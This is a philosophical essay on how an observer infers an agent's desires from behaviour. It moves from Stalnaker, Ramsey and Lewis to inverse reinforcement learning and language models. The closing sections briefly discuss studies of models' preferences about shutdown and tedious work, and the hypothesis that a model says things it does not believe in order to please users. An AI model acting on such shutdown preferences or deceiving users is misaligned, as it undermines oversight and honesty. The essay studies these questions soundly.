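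Stanley replies that the independent argument fails because it uses "possibility" in two senses. A mathematician may say that there are two possibilities and then prove that one of them is absurd. In this sense, deciding what to do is a matter of distinguishing possibilities. But Stalnaker needs the possibilities to be ways the world could really have been, and there aren't enough of these to explain what people do. In an example Stanley takes from Hartry Field, someone who knows little mathematics hears of a $1,000 prize for drawing a map that needs more than four colours. He would behave very differently if the prize were for dividing a 60-degree angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. Both tasks are impossible, so if contents are sets of worlds, the two desires have the same content, the empty set.

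This is especially awkward for the counterfactual analysis, because it starts from dispositions that distinguish the two desires but assigns them contents that don't. The interpreter could instead use epistemic possibilities, the ways the world might be as far as the agent can tell. Stalnaker rejects this because it brings the agent's state of mind into an account meant to explain states of mind. That reason doesn't apply to an interpreter who already knows what the agent believes.

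In *Responses*, Stalnaker says he would prefer to treat worlds as the cells of a partition that makes all the distinctions relevant to the purposes at hand. This supports using simple tables like those for Nora and Hanna, in which one row stands for many worlds. But grouping real possibilities can't provide the extra distinctions that Field's example requires.

### Being moved without wanting

In the cases so far, the difficulty has been to identify what the agent wants. Critics of the dispositional theory also describe people who are disposed to bring about something they don't want at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault. The thought makes her so nervous that she serves that way. If her belief is true, she double-faults, so the rule lists double-faulting as something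 she may want. The belief-based version of the theory doesn't exclude this case either because her action, unlike a stutter, depends on what she believes it will bring about.

The interpreter can deal with this case by considering more of the player's dispositions. A player who had taken a bribe to double-fault would use other means if necessary, such as hitting the ball straight into the net. The nervous player wouldn't, and she would take a deep breath if she thought it would prevent the double fault.

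A harder example is Warren Quinn's man, now known as Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio near him that is off. Graham Oddie, in his chapter of the volume edited by Lauria and Deonna, uses a version of the example against Stalnaker's definition of desire. In this version, a demon has planted a chip in Radioman's brain, so that whenever he believes he can turn on a radio within reach, he turns it on. He doesn't like the sound, doesn't enjoy turning radios on, and would be just as happy if there were no radios. He has tried to stop and can't. Oddie concludes that Radioman has no reason to turn on radios and doesn't want them to be on.

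Oddie contrasts Radioman with Radiowoman, who has the same disposition because a radio's being on seems good to her. The prospect attracts her, and she feels satisfied when she hears the radio come on. Oddie takes this to support his own theory, on which to want something is for it to appear good. Because appearances differ from judgements, Radiowoman can want the radio to be on while believing there is nothing good about it, just as a line can look longer than another to someone who knows they are equal.

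A defender of dispositions could again consider what else Radioman would do. He doesn't buy batteries or fetch radios from the next room, as he might if he wanted radios to be on. But this reply conflicts with the treatment of Millie. If an interpreter may narrow her desire to one for fresh milk, they may also narrow Radioman's to a desire that any radio within his reach be on, which makes the radio next door irrelevant. Besides, the demon could install a better chip that also makes him buy batteries and plan trips to places with radios. Then it would be less obvious that he has no such desire. One might say instead that he has a desire he hates, as some smokers hate their craving for cigarettes. His efforts to stop don't rule this out, since smokers also try to stop.

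Theories on which desires have the *function* of producing action handle the tennis player well, because causing a double fault isn't the function of a belief that one will double-fault. They help less with Radioman. His chip didn't get a purpose from natural selection or learning, but the demon designed it to turn on radios, so whether he has a desire depends on whether a designer can provide the right kind of purpose. Oddie also allows that the demon may have given Radiowoman her desire. If so, her desire and Radioman's disposition have the same kind of origin, and a theory that relies on origins provides little basis for attributing a desire to her but not to him.

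The encyclopedia mentions that the action-based theory could include other elements, such as dispositions to feel pleasure. Radioman takes no pleasure in radios being on, so on this version he would not desire it. This would concede more about what a desire is than about its content, since feelings might determine whether someone has a desire while dispositions to act still determine what it is for. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva instead argues that motivation is enough for desire, and he responds both to Radioman and to the objection that intentions and habits motivate people without being desires.

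A similar dispute concerns people who act from a sense of what is good. Suppose a father goes to a parents' meeting at his son's school because he thinks it would be good to go, although he would much rather stay at home. Some philosophers say that his judgement moves him without any desire to go. Appealing to functions doesn't answer them, since it may be the function of such judgements to move people. A defender of the action-based theory can reply that beliefs about what is good can't move anyone on their own. Another reply uses Lewis's result in decision theory that inconsistencies follow if a rational person is always motivated to make something true exactly to the extent that she believes it good. Other philosophers have answered with different formulations of the connection between desire and goodness. An interpreter who only wants to predict whether the father will go doesn't need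 to settle this dispute, but it matters more if she wants to know whether he would be pleased to hear that the school had cancelled the meeting.

### Wanting what no action could bring about

The opposite objection is that people have desires that don't dispose them to act. The encyclopedia's examples are wanting pi to be a rational number, wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does.

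The rule can't identify a desire never to have been born, whatever the agent does. She was born in every world in which she acts, so none of these worlds is in |D|, the set of worlds where her desire is fulfilled. But the rule requires |D| to contain every world in which she acts and her operative beliefs are true. This is possible only if there are no such worlds, in which case every other desire meets the requirement too.

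One response is that desires no action could help to fulfil are only wishes. *Whimsical Desires* agrees that this makes some of them seem less than full-blooded, but argues that they can have a "borrowed seriousness" when they come from concern for other people. A father whose daughter longs to meet a dragon might, for her sake, seriously want there to be dragons. If that is a real desire, the theory still leaves it out, even if we call it a wish.

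Wall's *Are there passive desires?* (2009) discusses desires that can be fulfilled only if the agent does not act, such as a mother's desire that her daughter pass her exams on her own. If this desire disposed the mother to do what she believed would fulfil it, she would seem disposed to interfere and so prevent what she wants. The encyclopedia cites Wall for the reply that even these desires involve dispositions to act, though moderately reasonable people are unlikely to act on them.

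An interpreter can also consider what the mother refrains from doing. She might turn down a friend's offer to coach her daughter. If she correctly believes that her daughter will pass without help, turning down the offer leads to what she wants. If she expects her daughter to fail without help, neither coaching nor leaving the girl alone will lead to the girl passing entirely through her own work. The interpreter then has to ask what the mother would do if she had more confidence in her daughter.

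This method becomes less informative as the imagined circumstances become stranger. *Whimsical Desires* objects that if triggering conditions can be broad enough, it will always make sense to attribute a disposition. We could say that the father is disposed to get his daughter a dragon, since he would buy one if he thought a shop sold them, and that claim is still fairly definite. It is much less clear what someone would do if she thought she could make pi rational, and there is no possible world in which to assess the results. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some of the metaphysical assumptions behind objections to dispositional theories of desire. But even if some dispositions have very remote triggers, an interpreter can't use them without some idea of how they would manifest.

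Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are imaginary beings who want sunshine but have no dispositions to act. Grant and Phillips-Brown allow that their principle may not apply to such beings. The rule fails completely for them because there are no actions to put in the table. If the Weather Watchers are possible, their desires must get their contents from something else, such as what they would feel when the sun came out.

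Grief is a more ordinary case. *Whimsical Desires* observes that the hopeless desires of bereaved people do dispose them to act, but not in ways that would help fulfil those desires. A widower who wants his wife back may lay the table for two, though he knows that she is dead and that the second plate won't bring her back. An interpreter who assumes that all the widower's beliefs are true will conclude that he wants two plates on the table.

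## Inferring the goals of an agent whose beliefs are unknown

The interpreter who watches the widower lay the table knows that he believes his wife is dead. A passer-by who looks in at the window doesn't know this, and may conclude that he wants company and is expecting a guest, which would explain the second plate just as well. Behaviour constrains beliefs and desires only in combination, so a mistake about one can offset a mistake about the other, and the explanation will still fit what the agent does.

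### The trade-off between belief and value

Ada and her fruit bowl show how this works when beliefs and desires come in degrees. Ada believes to degree p that the apple is on the left and the pear on the right. Otherwise, she thinks, they are the other way round. Let a be the value she puts on getting the apple, and b the value she puts on getting the pear. Reaching left then has an expected value of pa + (1 − p)b, and reaching right has an expected value of pb + (1 − p)a. The strength of her preference for reaching left is the difference between the two:

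(2p − 1)(a − b).

Suppose Ada will pay up to 60 cents to reach left instead of right. If we measure values in euros, the strength of her preference is 0.6. Here are three of the ways to arrive at that figure:

| Ada's confidence that the apple is on the left (p) | How much more she values the apple (a − b) | Strength of her preference for left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
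| 0.2 | −1 | −0.6 × −1 = 0.6 |

In the first row, Ada is fairly confident and mildly prefers apples. In the second, she is less confident, but her preference for apples is twice as strong. In the third, she prefers pears and thinks the pear is probably on the left. This is a probabilistic version of the pear reading, which the permutation argument extended to everything else she does. Any value of p except 0.5 will fit, as long as a − b is 0.6/(2p − 1). If p is 0.51, the apple must be worth €30 more to her than the pear. An observer who rejects this value on the grounds that nobody cares that much about apples is already making an assumption about what people want.

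The observer could instead hold up both pieces of fruit and ask Ada to choose. Her choice shows which she prefers only if she can tell which is which, so the observer still has to know something about her beliefs.

### Ramsey's bets

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Ramsey separates belief from value by starting with a case in which the agent has no preference between two actions. If Ada doesn't care which way she reaches, then (2p − 1)(a − b) is zero, so either p is 0.5 or she values the apple and the pear equally. If we know that she prefers one of the fruits, we can infer that p is 0.5 without knowing which she prefers or by how much.

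Ramsey applies this to bets. The observer offers Ada two:

- an apple if a coin lands heads, and a pear if it lands tails;
- a pear if it lands heads, and an apple if it lands tails.

If she would choose an apple over a pear, but doesn't mind which of these bets she gets, she believes to degree one half that the coin will land heads. This assumes that the coin doesn't matter to her in any other way. Ramsey calls a proposition *ethically neutral* if the agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it is true. "It will rain this afternoon" would be a poor choice if Ada were planning a picnic.

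The observer can then use the coin to compare values. MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023) explain the general rule in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*. If the agent is indifferent between "ω₁ if heads, ω₄ otherwise" and "ω₂ if heads, ω₃ otherwise", the difference in value between ω₁ and ω₂ is the same as the difference between ω₃ and ω₄. For example, if Ada is indifferent between an apple for certain and a bet that gives her a melon on heads and a pear on tails, the apple is halfway in value between the pear and the melon. With enough prizes, the observer can construct a whole scale of value.

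The last step is to measure other beliefs. Say the pear is at 0 on Ada's scale, a peach at 8 and the melon at 10. The observer offers her either the peach, or a bet that gives her the melon if the apple is on the left side of the bowl and the pear if it isn't. If she is indifferent, she believes to degree 0.8 that the apple is on the left. The observer can now reject the second row of the table.

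*Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) points out that this last step works only if the agent's preferences among gambles fit expected utility theory and the observer has already determined her utilities. A cautious person's preferences may not fit the theory. Suppose Ada gives the better prize in an even bet a weight of only 0.4. She will still be indifferent between the first two bets, because her caution affects both equally. But when she is indifferent between the apple and the bet on the melon, the apple's utility is only four tenths of the way from the pear's to the melon's, and the observer will wrongly put it halfway. Ethical neutrality has also caused problems, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that doesn't need it.

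For an observer who doesn't know what Ada believes, the most serious assumption is that she understands the options. Imagine that she learned the words "apple" and "pear" the wrong way round. She prefers pears and thinks the pear is probably on the left, as in the third row. When the observer offers her an apple or a pear, she asks for the "apple". When the observer offers a melon if "the apple" is on the left, she thinks the bet is about the pear and treats it as a good one. She answers as someone in the first row would, so the observer records p = 0.8 and a preference for apples. With Ramsey's method, the observer can tell the first row from the second, but can tell the first from the third only if they already know what Ada thinks the bets are about. The method also requires Ada to believe that the observer will pay, and such bets are hard to offer to a baby or a dog.

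### Assuming that the agent makes sense

In everyday life, people settle on the first row, or something like it, by using the rough rules about other people that Papineau mentioned. Several philosophers have tried to turn such rules into principles of interpretation.

Elliott sets out two such principles that Lewis used in 1974. Under *Rationalisation*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. All three rows in Ada's table meet this condition. Under *Charity*, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis suggests that there should therefore be a common way of learning from experience that would lead to our beliefs given our evidence, and to Karl's beliefs given his evidence. There should also be common basic values that would lead to our desires given our beliefs, and to his desires given his beliefs.

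Charity excludes the third row if Ada has looked at the bowl and seen an apple on the left. It can sometimes help with the second row too. Suppose Ada has only glimpsed the bowl in poor light. She takes another look, and the price she will pay to reach left rises from 60 to 90 cents. All three rows can accommodate this:

| | Confidence before | Confidence after | Effect of the look on the odds that the apple is on the left |
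|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.8 | 0.95 | Multiplies them by 4.75 |
| Second row | 0.65 | 0.725 | Multiplies them by about 1.42 |
| Third row | 0.2 | 0.05 | Divides them by 4.75 |

Suppose Ada takes each look to be equally informative and independent of the others, so that a further look has the same effect on the odds as the last one. She will then pay about 98 cents on the first reading and about €1.16 on the second, so the observer can distinguish them. But on the third reading she will pay the same prices as on the first, however many times she looks. To reject the third reading, the observer has to assume that seeing an apple on the left doesn't make people more confident that it is on the right.

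Lewis later divided the constraints differently. *Principles of fit* connect an agent's beliefs and desires with its evidence and behaviour. Lewis expected these to leave the contents of beliefs and desires badly underdetermined, so he added *principles of humanity*. These are presumptions about which hypotheses people find plausible before they have any evidence, and about what they are likely to believe and want. For example, Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible.

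Davidson's principle of charity gives more weight to truth. His interpreter assumes that a speaker is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true. This can conflict with the assumption that her beliefs fit her evidence. Suppose someone has swapped the apple and the pear since Ada last looked. If she reaches left, an interpreter who tries to attribute true beliefs to her will say that she knows the pear is there and wants it. One who considers her evidence will say that she wants the apple and is mistaken about where it is, which is surely right. Davidson can accept this, since he doesn't require every belief to be true, but he then needs another way to decide which beliefs are mistaken.

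McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, makes the more general objection that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he thinks is absurd. A philosopher who hopes to refute scepticism might welcome this result, but it seems a lot to conclude from how people interpret each other.

Dennett's interpreter assumes that a system has the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been able to observe, and that it does what would best serve its goals. This works well for a chess computer, but people often act foolishly. Lewis's principle of rationalisation seems to face the same difficulty. Elliott replies on Lewis's behalf that people need only be "near-enough" rational, and that Lewis regarded decision theory as an idealisation. This is much more realistic, but the more mistakes the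 interpreter allows for, the more interpretations fit what the agent does. If Ada may be paying 60 cents out of habit, the interpreter may learn nothing from the price about her desires for fruit.

It is also unclear how precisely we can infer an agent's beliefs using charity. If reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same glimpse of the bowl, we can't use charity to determine whether Ada's confidence is 0.8 or 0.65. If only one conclusion is reasonable, many real people will fail to reach it, and an interpreter who assumes they reached it will misdescribe them.

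In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admits that he had stated his problem in too individualistic a way. To interpret Karl, we also have to consider others of his kind. Ada may respond strangely to apples, but we can find out how brain states like hers usually work in humans. We don't have this information about a new kind of agent, and we have less reason to presume that it wants what people want.

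### Rewards and planners

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer an agent's *reward function* from its behavior. The reward function specifies how good each action is for the agent in each situation. Most methods assume that the agent chooses the best action, or at least that it is more likely to choose better actions.

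Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this assumption. They separate the agent's reward function from its *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the agent's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. They suppose that the observer knows the agent's whole *policy*, meaning what it does in every situation, and wants to divide this policy into a planner and a reward function.

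Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Ada's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything.

The simplest explanation may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and reward function.

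| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants to do |

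A realistic explanation would need much more detail. For example, people will pay more for things after thinking of an irrelevant large number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They offer this as a conjecture, with informal arguments. How simple an explanation is also depends on the programming language we write it in.

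They have a stronger argument that simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. If we negate the correct reward function and change the correct planner so that it treats each reward as its negative, the behaviour stays the same, and the program needs to be only slightly longer. This resembles the change from the first row of Ada's original table to the third, except that there we reversed her beliefs along with her values and left her rational.

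The counterfactual analysis excludes the reversed planner, because it assumes that people's actions would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. Lewis's principles would exclude the second absurd explanation, since a basic desire to do a long list of unrelated things in particular situations is hardly natural. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these *normative*, and say that observation alone can't establish them. Because people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, they conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. They hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

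Later researchers have mostly looked for assumptions weaker than perfect rationality but still useful. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour depends on reward from cases where the reward is known. For instance, an observer could tell people which fruit to get and record their mistakes. The observer then doesn't have to guess the planner, but does have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

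In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider agents that are still learning how to get what they want, so an early mistake needn't show anything about an agent's goals. They make assumptions about how the agent improves, for example that its average shortfall from the best strategy eventually disappears. Under some assumptions of this kind, they prove that certain methods of inferring the agent's reward work. In other cases, they prove that no such guarantee is possible.

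The trade-off between belief and value also appears in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An agent's beliefs are easier to infer if we know its goal. For example, a player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so we can value a win at 1 and a loss at 0, and use the player's choices to estimate what they expect. But without restrictions on beliefs or values, behaviour doesn't determine both.

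Even if we know exactly what an agent expects, many reward functions predict the same behaviour. Roughly, we can add a bonus for entering the kitchen as long as we subtract it when the agent leaves. The paper reports a proof that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards except for a constant. This is useful for rational agents whose beliefs we know, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

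Sometimes the observer only needs to predict what an agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions are possible given our uncertainty about an agent's model of the world. On all three readings in Ada's original table, she will reach left again if nothing changes. But if someone shows her where each piece of fruit is, she will take the apple on the first two readings and the pear on the third. So the observer can make some predictions without knowing what she wants, but they are less reliable when her beliefs are about to change.

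### Language models

If a dog waits for its owner to leave the kitchen and then takes a sausage from the table, an observer can learn something about the dog's beliefs, because dogs obviously like sausages. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of AI systems, and that this leaves attributions "very underdetermined".

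Some philosophers nevertheless see a good case for attributing desires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss *interpretationism*, which they associate with Dennett and Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation lets us easily make accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances. The hypothesis that an apple wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants this.

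Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do much better. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may then say that she teaches students and reads French. It is much easier to explain this by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor than by describing its training and billions of internal numbers, though the latter is possible in principle. They add that models can invent a name for something and then refer to it by that name. Standard theories hold that introducing a name requires an intention, so this is some evidence that models have intentions.

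The argument depends on interpretationism, which many philosophers reject. It is compatible with a model being inconsistent sometimes, but not almost all the time. It also supports attributing *some* beliefs and desires to a model more clearly than it supports attributing any particular ones. If several combinations of beliefs and desires predict a model's behaviour equally well, an interpretationist can say that the model has attitudes without being able to say what it wants.

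Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire and ask whether language models have the dispositions that desires require. They think models have internal states that represent the world, but find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. As evidence for desires, they mention that models writing software can divide a task into parts, test their code, and change their plans when something goes wrong, which looks like using different means to the same end. On the other hand, the user sets the goal, each session usually starts without memory of the last, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a request.

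They think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in a question's wording can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see all its behaviour as promoting one goal. They suggest two possible replies. One is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so a model playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry it wrote yesterday. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because it doesn't always say what it believes.

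The first reply makes the rule for desires harder to apply. The rule requires an interpreter to change an agent's beliefs while its desires stay the same. With a language model, the interpreter can try to do this by starting the same conversation many times and giving the model different information each time. But if changing the wording can create a new agent with new desires, the interpreter can't be sure that all the results concern the same desire.

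The second reply uses the trade-off between belief and desire. If we can assume that a model doesn't believe what it says, we can attribute almost any stable goal to it, whatever it says. The reply would be convincing only if we had independent evidence of what the model believes.

Recent experiments have found different degrees of stability in models' choices. Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, asked eight models to make trade-offs involving things like shutdown, restrictions on their abilities and leisure time. Of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only 5 showed what Mikaelson considers meaningful coherence. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do them. It found stable preferences, including an aversion to tedious work, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The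 results may differ because models had improved, or because choosing a task and then doing it is quite unlike choosing in a story about being shut down.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the score a model assigns to each option on a menu as a measure of that option's utility to the model. The models' choices were coherent with respect to economic content, but irrelevant features also affected them. Even a perfectly stable score would leave the problem of Ada's 60 cents. The score measures how strongly a model favours an option, which may depend on both the result the model expects and how much it values that result.

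Researchers can also look inside a language model, which they can't easily do with Ada. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) connects this with the difference between Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour to go on, and Lewis's, who knows all the physical facts. Chalmers wants to use facts about a system's computations and environment to work out its attitudes. Suppose researchers found that one of Ada's internal states was active when an apple was in front of her but not when a pear was, and that the same state led her to reach left. That would be good evidence against the third row, and it wouldn't depend on what she wanted.

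Goldstein and Levinstein expect this kind of access to make goals easier to infer, at least for those who identify beliefs and desires with internal representations. But in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) suspect that even perfect access to a model's internal states may be neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether it has desires. For instance, to tell whether a state is a belief or just something the model accepts for one task, researchers have to see how it affects behaviour when the circumstances change. This seems right, and it applies equally to desires. Finding a state that represents apples doesn't show whether the system wants apples, expects them or is trying to avoid them.

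### Desires and moral status

Goldstein and Levinstein give moral status as one reason to care whether language models have desires. According to one important view, to harm someone is to frustrate their desires, so it might be possible to harm a system that has desires. They add that something else, such as consciousness, may also be necessary.

Interpretationism can't show that a system is conscious. Lederman and Mahowald stress that a system can have desires in the interpretationist's sense without being conscious or sentient, and they make no claims about whether language models are. They point out that, on many views, spiders and fish have desires too. So if consciousness is necessary for moral status, an interpreter who correctly attributes a desire to a language model still doesn't know whether frustrating that desire would harm it.

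If having desires is enough, identifying them correctly matters. *AI Revealed Preferences* describes its results as relevant to the study of AI welfare, and reports that models choose shorter tasks when the work is tedious. The models may want to avoid tedium, or they may want to please the user and believe that nobody wants to read a long alphabetical list. Someone who wanted to satisfy the models' desire would give them more interesting work in the first case, but in the second might only need to tell them that the user would welcome a long list.
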